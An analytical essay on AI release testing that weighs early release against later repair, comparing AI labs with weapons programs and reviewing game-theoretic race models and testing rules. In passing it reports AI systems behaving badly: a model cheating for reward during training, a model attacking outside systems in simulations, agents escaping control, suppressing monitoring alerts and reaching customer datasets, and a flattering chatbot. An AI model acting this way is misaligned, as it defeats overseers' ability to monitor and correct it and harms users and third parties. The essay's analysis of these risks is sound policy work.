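Overlap saves time if tests take longer than p × (L − E), where p is the probability of a serious fault, L is the length of a late repair and E is the length of an early one. The next table uses this break-even condition to show how high p must be, for a given L, before waiting for a test saves time. The calculation is based on the assumptions that the test finds every serious fault and that an early repair takes no time, both of which favor waiting.

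| Late repair or delay | Length | A 7-day test saves time if p is above | A 28-day test saves time if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, until the old version returned | 5 days | Never saves time | Never saves time |
| Fable 5 | 19 days | 37% | Never saves time |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | About 38 days | 18% | 74% |
| Mark 14 torpedo | 22 months | 1% | 4% |
| F-35's TR-3 upgrade | About 3 years | 0.6% | 3% |

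AI developers have repaired released models in days or weeks, while the military has often taken years to repair weapons. If both faced a one-week test, an AI company that counted only its own time would therefore have a much better case for releasing early than a weapons builder would.

But weapons tests usually take far longer than a week. A 12-month test would save time against a three-year repair if p were above 33 percent. That threshold is close to the 37 percent for a one-week test and Fable 5's 19 days. AI repairs are much faster than weapons repairs, but AI tests are faster too, and the break-even point depends on the ratio of test time to repair time. On these figures, the case for early release is not obviously stronger for AI than for weapons.

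An early repair also takes some time. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos was learning to cheat during training by earning rewards without doing the task properly. It went back to an earlier version of the model and lost three days of training. Anthropic suspects that flaws of the same general kind contributed to the incidents in its cybersecurity tests, after which it paused some training for several weeks. To check the link, it trained a model on 80 flawed exercises, and in simulations that model would attack outside systems. These two cases are the closest AI has to a direct comparison of E with L, although they were not the same fault found early and late.

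Fixing problems early can also take a lot of work. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training exercises for about a month while it checked the exercises, and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work and paused most new product features. The company did not say whether any of this delayed a model's release.

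#### When a model cannot be recalled

All these quick repairs depended on the company keeping the model on its own computers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, so that anyone can run a copy. Paul Roetzer, founder of the Marketing AI Institute, said of the GPT-4o case that with an open model, "you can't roll these things back". The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it or delete the old one.

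A published model is harder to repair than a weapon because nobody can order everyone who has a copy to stop using it or to limit how they use it. The Army could order its units to stop using faulty trailers, and the Air Force could limit the loads on its C-5s. If the fault is that the model helps criminals, the people who want that help are the most likely to keep the faulty version. L then has no meaningful value, as with the DIVAD gun, and skipping tests to save a few weeks is hard to justify on grounds of time alone.

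### How often do early releases go wrong?

These cases help to estimate L but provide very little evidence about p. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness between May 2024 and May 2025, and reported withdrawing one. That is 20 percent, but with only five updates, the 95 percent interval runs from under 1 percent to about 72 percent, which includes almost every break-even point in the table above.

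The cases are also a biased sample, because people rarely publish an account of how little testing a successful update had or how much time the developer saved. A list of withdrawals therefore makes early release look more dangerous than it is.

Unreported failures have the opposite effect. California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Most of the dates and delays above also come from the two companies, which had reasons to present their pauses as large sacrifices and their repairs as quick and thorough. No outside auditor has examined AI schedules as GAO has examined those of weapons programs.

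### Who bears the cost?

OpenAI lost a few days over the GPT-4o update, but any harm fell on people who had asked a flattering chatbot for advice. OpenAI admitted it had not fully recognized how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal matters. As a hypothetical example, if one in 100,000 of its weekly users acted on bad advice that the old version would not have given, that would be 5,000 people. Restoring the old version would not have undone their decisions.

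Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's test schedule, yet the agents gained access to five of its customers' datasets, and Hugging Face had to investigate the attack. The break-even condition leaves out this harm. Lawsuits like California's are one way to make the developer pay for such harm, but they come months later and may fail.

Withdrawing a model also harms people other than its developer. Fable 5's customers lost access for 19 days because of a fault that, by Anthropic's account, gave attackers nothing they could not get from other models. A government that can order a quick withdrawal may prevent serious harm, but it may also interrupt useful work when the fault is minor.

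### Faults that nobody notices

The GPT-4o fault was easy to spot because users could see it in their own conversations. Anthropic's was not, and the company might have taken longer than three months to find it if OpenAI's disclosure had not prompted a search. A fault that neither testers nor users notice causes no recorded delay, so a developer could mistake a flawed early release for a successful one.

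More testing helps only if the tests resemble real use. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that companies' published tests may not have reflected how they used their models internally. He also called the AI tools that investigators used to review the Hugging Face agents' records "super, super unreliable" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). According to Boone, OpenAI reported later in the year that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable.

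Outside reviewers also have doubts about Anthropic's methods. In a February 2026 report, the company argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's later claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR thought this was probably true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If METR's doubts are justified, a model's record of passing tests and causing no known trouble is only weak evidence that a more capable successor will be safe to release quickly.

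## What happens to race models if testing costs less time than they assume?

Race models describe mathematically how rivals choose between speed and safety. They usually assume that safety slows a developer down. If testing takes less time than they assume, some of their predictions change a great deal and others hardly change.

### Safety as a handicap

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, built a model that later researchers often start from. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score in the race is:

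Score = capability − s

The team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score. That point often decides the race when µ is small, because the teams then have similar capabilities, and it seldom does when µ is large. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the result is:

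Chance of disaster = 1 − µ ÷ (e × n), or zero once µ reaches e × n

Reducing the penalty for safety has the same effect as raising µ. If full precautions subtract half a point instead of one, capability differences count for twice as much, so µ effectively doubles. The table applies the formulas to two teams with an enmity of 1.

| µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
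|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Starting from µ = 1, halving how much safety slows a team eliminates the risk of disaster if the teams know nothing, but only cuts it from 67 to 42 percent if they know everything. This is because a team that can see a close rival still has a reason to skimp on safety. As the slowdown shrinks further, the risk approaches zero in all three cases.

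That hopeful result depends on how the model treats disasters. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in the model leaves every team with nothing, which gives each team a strong reason of its own to prevent one.

### When the slightest speed advantage wins

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) include speed directly in their model in *To regulate or not*. A safe player advances one step per round, and its precautions reduce its payoff by c. An unsafe player advances s steps per round, where s is greater than 1, and has no such reduction. (Here s means speed, not the safety level above.) The first to finish wins a large prize, and each round also brings a small benefit. A player who always skips safety loses everything with probability p. Over time, players copy whichever strategy earns more.

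In a short race the prize matters far more than c or the small benefits, and two thresholds determine what happens:

- Players do better on average if everyone is safe when p > 1 − 1/s.
- Players tend to choose safety only when p > 1 − 1/(3s).

Between the thresholds, players rush even though they would all be better off if nobody did.

| Speed of unsafe player (s) | Safety is better for the group if p is above | Players tend to choose safety if p is above |
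|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 83% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 78% |
| 1.25 | 20% | 73% |
| 1.05 | 5% | 68% |

This dilemma is more common when safety takes less time. When s is 1.05, rushing benefits the group only if the risk is below 5 percent, but players keep rushing until the risk reaches 68 percent. They do so because an unsafe player always finishes ahead of a safe one, however small its advantage. The unsafe player takes the whole prize unless it suffers a setback, and even then the safe player doesn't get the prize.

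If s were exactly 1, the two would tie. With c small enough to ignore, any risk would then make safety the better choice, and the dilemma would disappear. The prediction therefore depends much less on the size of the speed advantage than on whether that advantage is certain, and the weapons record gives good reason to doubt that it is.

In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the prize, and unsafe players become rare if the risk of a setback or getting caught is high enough. Han and colleagues also warn against requiring safety everywhere, because below the lower threshold the group gains from moving fast.

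### A race with rework

Suppose instead that a fault takes time to repair. In an invented race of 50 steps, a player who tests moves one step per round and finishes in 50 rounds. A player who rushes moves 1.25 steps per round and would finish in 40 rounds, but has a 50 percent chance of a fault that takes another 25 rounds to repair. The rusher therefore finishes in 40 or 65 rounds, an average of 52.5. Rushing is slower on average, but the rusher still wins half of the races against a player who tests.

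Two players who start level gain nothing from this gamble, since each has an even chance of winning whatever they choose. But a player who starts five steps behind always loses if both test. If that player rushes, it has a half chance of finishing in 44 rounds and winning. The table shows the leader's chance of winning, assuming faults are independent.

| | Laggard tests | Laggard rushes |
|---|---|---|
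| **Leader tests** | 100% | 50% |
| **Leader rushes** | 50% | 75% |

If the laggard rushes, the leader does better by rushing too. But if the leader rushes, the laggard does better by testing and hoping the leader has a fault. No pair of fixed choices is stable. In the standard game theory solution, each player chooses at random, rushing two-thirds of the time. Players who care only about winning will therefore often skip tests that would save them time on average.

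The size of the speed advantage matters much more here than in the model without rework. If the leader tests, a trailing player can overtake it only when the gap is smaller than 50 × (s − 1) steps. At a speed of s = 1.25 that is 12.5 steps, but at s = 1.05 it is only 2.5, so a player who starts five steps behind gains nothing by rushing.

The gamble also depends on the winner taking everything. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI competition has no finish line and that rivals soon copy a leader's methods. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. If coming second is that small a loss, a developer that is behind has less reason to take the risk.

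### Do people who fall behind gamble?

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han only weakly supports this idea. Unsafe play was half a step faster per round, and they analyzed 2,888 decisions by 338 people recruited online. The winner of each race received 100 units, worth £2, but could lose everything through a setback.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
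|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

The higher share in the 10 percent group was statistically significant, but the researchers added that group after seeing how the others behaved. About 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group, so some of the difference may be due to who took part.

The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. Players who had just chosen Safe had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The payoffs help explain this, because matching the opponent was a sensible way to earn money. Over an average race of nine rounds with a maximum risk of 60 percent, always playing Safe against a Safe opponent earns 59 units, while always playing Unsafe earns about 49. Against an opponent who always plays Unsafe, always playing Safe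 earns about 5 units and always playing Unsafe about 27.

The evidence that players take more risks when they fall behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34 percent in one full version of the statistical model (p = 0.048) and 27 percent in the other (p = 0.11). But the estimates suggest that players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves were more likely to repeat it when they were ahead. In a simpler version that averages over these cases, leaders were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The experiment therefore does not establish that falling behind generally makes players more likely to choose Unsafe.

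*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with AI language models as the players and extends it to more than two companies. The language models' policies were more extreme and less varied than people's. Rushing never led to rework in this version either.

### When can rivals slow down together?

In the models above, players cannot adjust their speed as the danger grows. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time, from a complete pause to a maximum of 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below 1. A disaster could end both firms' profits, but only while the leading firm is ahead of safety research.

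A firm that keeps level with safety gives up 1 − g of its speed, so 1 − g is the price of safety in this model. Two other numbers matter: α, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β, the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. In the simplest case, the rate of disaster is the same however far ahead of safety the leader is. The outcome then depends on that rate:

| Rate of disaster | Outcome |
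|---|---|
| Below (1 − g) × (α − β) | Firms that start level with safety cannot sustain a safe pace |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or a safe pace can last |
| Above (1 − g) × α | A safe pace can last, but constant racing cannot |

Both cutoffs fall as safety takes less time. If α is 2 and β is 1, they are 0.5 and 1 when g is 0.5, and 0.1 and 0.2 when g is 0.9. A disaster rate of 0.3 would therefore rule out a lasting safe pace when g is 0.5 and constant racing when g is 0.9. This result is much more hopeful than that of Han and colleagues. But if the danger starts at zero and rises gradually, some levels of risk allow either a lasting safe pace or constant racing, even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

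Between the cutoffs, a firm that slows down alone may lose its lead. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as answering "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. In the paper's model, firms that want to stop together may still race until disaster if they detect each other's decisions slowly or doubt that the other is rational. Faster detection usually helps, but at moderate levels of trust it can backfire at first, because each firm prefers to wait until it sees the other stop.

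Secrecy about internal models has a similar effect. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that races secretly for L months gains a lead of L × (1 − g), measured in months of full-speed progress. If a firm uses a model privately for four months before releasing it, as with Claude Mythos, that lead would be two months if g is 0.5 but about 12 days if g is 0.9. Firms therefore also gain less from cheating when safety takes less time. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten the period of secrecy.

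### The White House Accord in a race model

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modeled three companies racing from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on research. Arriving early improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

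| Scenario | Share of computing power spent on research | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company slows to the common-rule level | 0.06% for that company, 35% for the others | Not given | 57% |
| Common rule, delay limited to 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule that is best for the companies together | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

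In this model, a short delay lowers a company's chance of winning only slightly, because being first helps but doesn't guarantee the prize. A lead of one year multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. By the same formula, a company that arrives 28 days after two equal rivals has a 31.8 percent chance of the prize instead of 33.3 percent, and one that arrives a week after them has a 33.0 percent chance.

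However, making safety work more effective does not slow the race. If safety work became 25 percent more productive and the companies kept their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the companies would respond by raising the share of their computing power spent on research from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance would fall only to 66 percent.

Gan applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It commits each company to internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and doesn't limit the speed of development, so Gan concluded that it would not slow the race. It could still reduce the danger. In the model, if every company raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25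 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, even though research would also speed up. Nobody yet knows whether the accord's audits will lead to anything like that increase.

These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from the AI Futures Project, while Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 percent. Gan set the value of a head start so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. If the chance of catastrophe is below 12 percent, no value makes the model fit. The best common rule cuts research almost to nothing, which is far more drastic than requiring a few weeks of tests.

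### If testing is cheap, why would anyone skip it?

If testing were no burden to companies and prevented delays, they would do it without any rules. The fact that people want rules is a good reason to be less optimistic about how easy testing is, because it suggests that testing does burden companies or that they don't receive all of its benefits.

One explanation is that a fault may harm only people other than the developer. In the break-even formula, a developer who never has to repair such a fault has a late repair time, L, of zero. Skipping the test then saves time even if the test takes none, because the test might reveal a fault that the developer would feel obliged to fix. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out this possibility, since everyone in it suffers equally from a disaster. In Gan's model, each company counts only a third of the danger its own research creates, and this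 calculation excludes losses to the public.

Suppose a test removes a 1 percent chance of an accident that would do $5 billion of harm. The test is worth $50 million to society, but only $5 million to a developer that would pay for a tenth of the harm.

| Cost of the test to the developer | Would the developer run it voluntarily? | Would a rule help society? |
|---|---|---|
| Under $5 million | Yes | It would change nothing |
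| $5 million to $50 million | No | Yes |
| Over $50 million | No | No, it would cost more than it saved |

A test can therefore be too burdensome for a developer to run voluntarily, even when the burden is small compared with the harm the test prevents. Lawsuits could also give the developer more reason to test, if they succeed and the developer can afford to pay the damages.

Another explanation is that a delay may set a company back further as AI does more of the research. In Gan's scenario, companies take about 15 months to cover the first half of the distance to the most advanced AI and about three months to cover the second. A two-week delay sets a company back by an average of about 2 percent of the total distance in the first half and 8 percent in the second. A test that sets a company back only slightly now could set it back several times as far later, when the models are most dangerous.

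Arbel and Tokson doubt that such a lead would last. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader and let rivals catch up. Even if they are right, a company that believes its lead will keep growing may decide that waiting is too risky.

### What would shared testing rules achieve?

If a shared rule makes every company it covers wait four weeks, none of them falls behind the others, but a company outside the rule gains four weeks on them all.

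When testing costs little time, such a rule is easy to accept and gives companies little reason to cheat. It mainly serves to make companies run tests that mostly benefit other people. It can also help when companies cut tests because they wrongly believe their rivals are cutting theirs. *Are you really in a race?* describes a similar mistake in the Cold War. In the late 1950s, US officials expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961, US intelligence found that the Soviet Union had four.

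But Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, which seems to conflict with the case for openness. The results differ partly because the teams in Armstrong's model choose a safety level once, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can see a rival speed up and respond. An auditor could reduce the conflict by confirming that a company had completed its tests, without disclosing how capable its model was.

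A rule about testing time also does little good if the tests are poor. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modeled the chance that tests will detect when an AI system has crossed a danger threshold. If the tests have a constant sensitivity r and the system is a distance d past the threshold, that chance is 1 − e^(−rd). At a distance of 1, tests detect the crossing 86 percent of the time if their sensitivity is 2, but 39 percent of the time if it is 0.5.

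When testing takes a lot of time, a shared rule can achieve more, because companies are less likely to test voluntarily. A single company that slows to the level the rule would set also reduces risk less than the rule would (only 27 percent as much in Gan's model). But companies gain more by secretly breaking the rule, so enforcing it requires faster detection and stronger penalties. The rule also gives a bigger advantage to competitors in countries that have not adopted it. And if the tests prevent little harm, the delay may do society more harm than good.

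Either kind of rule would benefit some companies more than others. In the invented race with rework, the player who starts five steps behind wins a third of the time when both players are free to rush, and never when both must test. A trailing player could therefore oppose a testing rule even if it made both players finish sooner on average. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of government intervention worry that it protects established companies. This example gives some support to that worry, although the leader benefits because the rule removes a gamble that could also harm other people.
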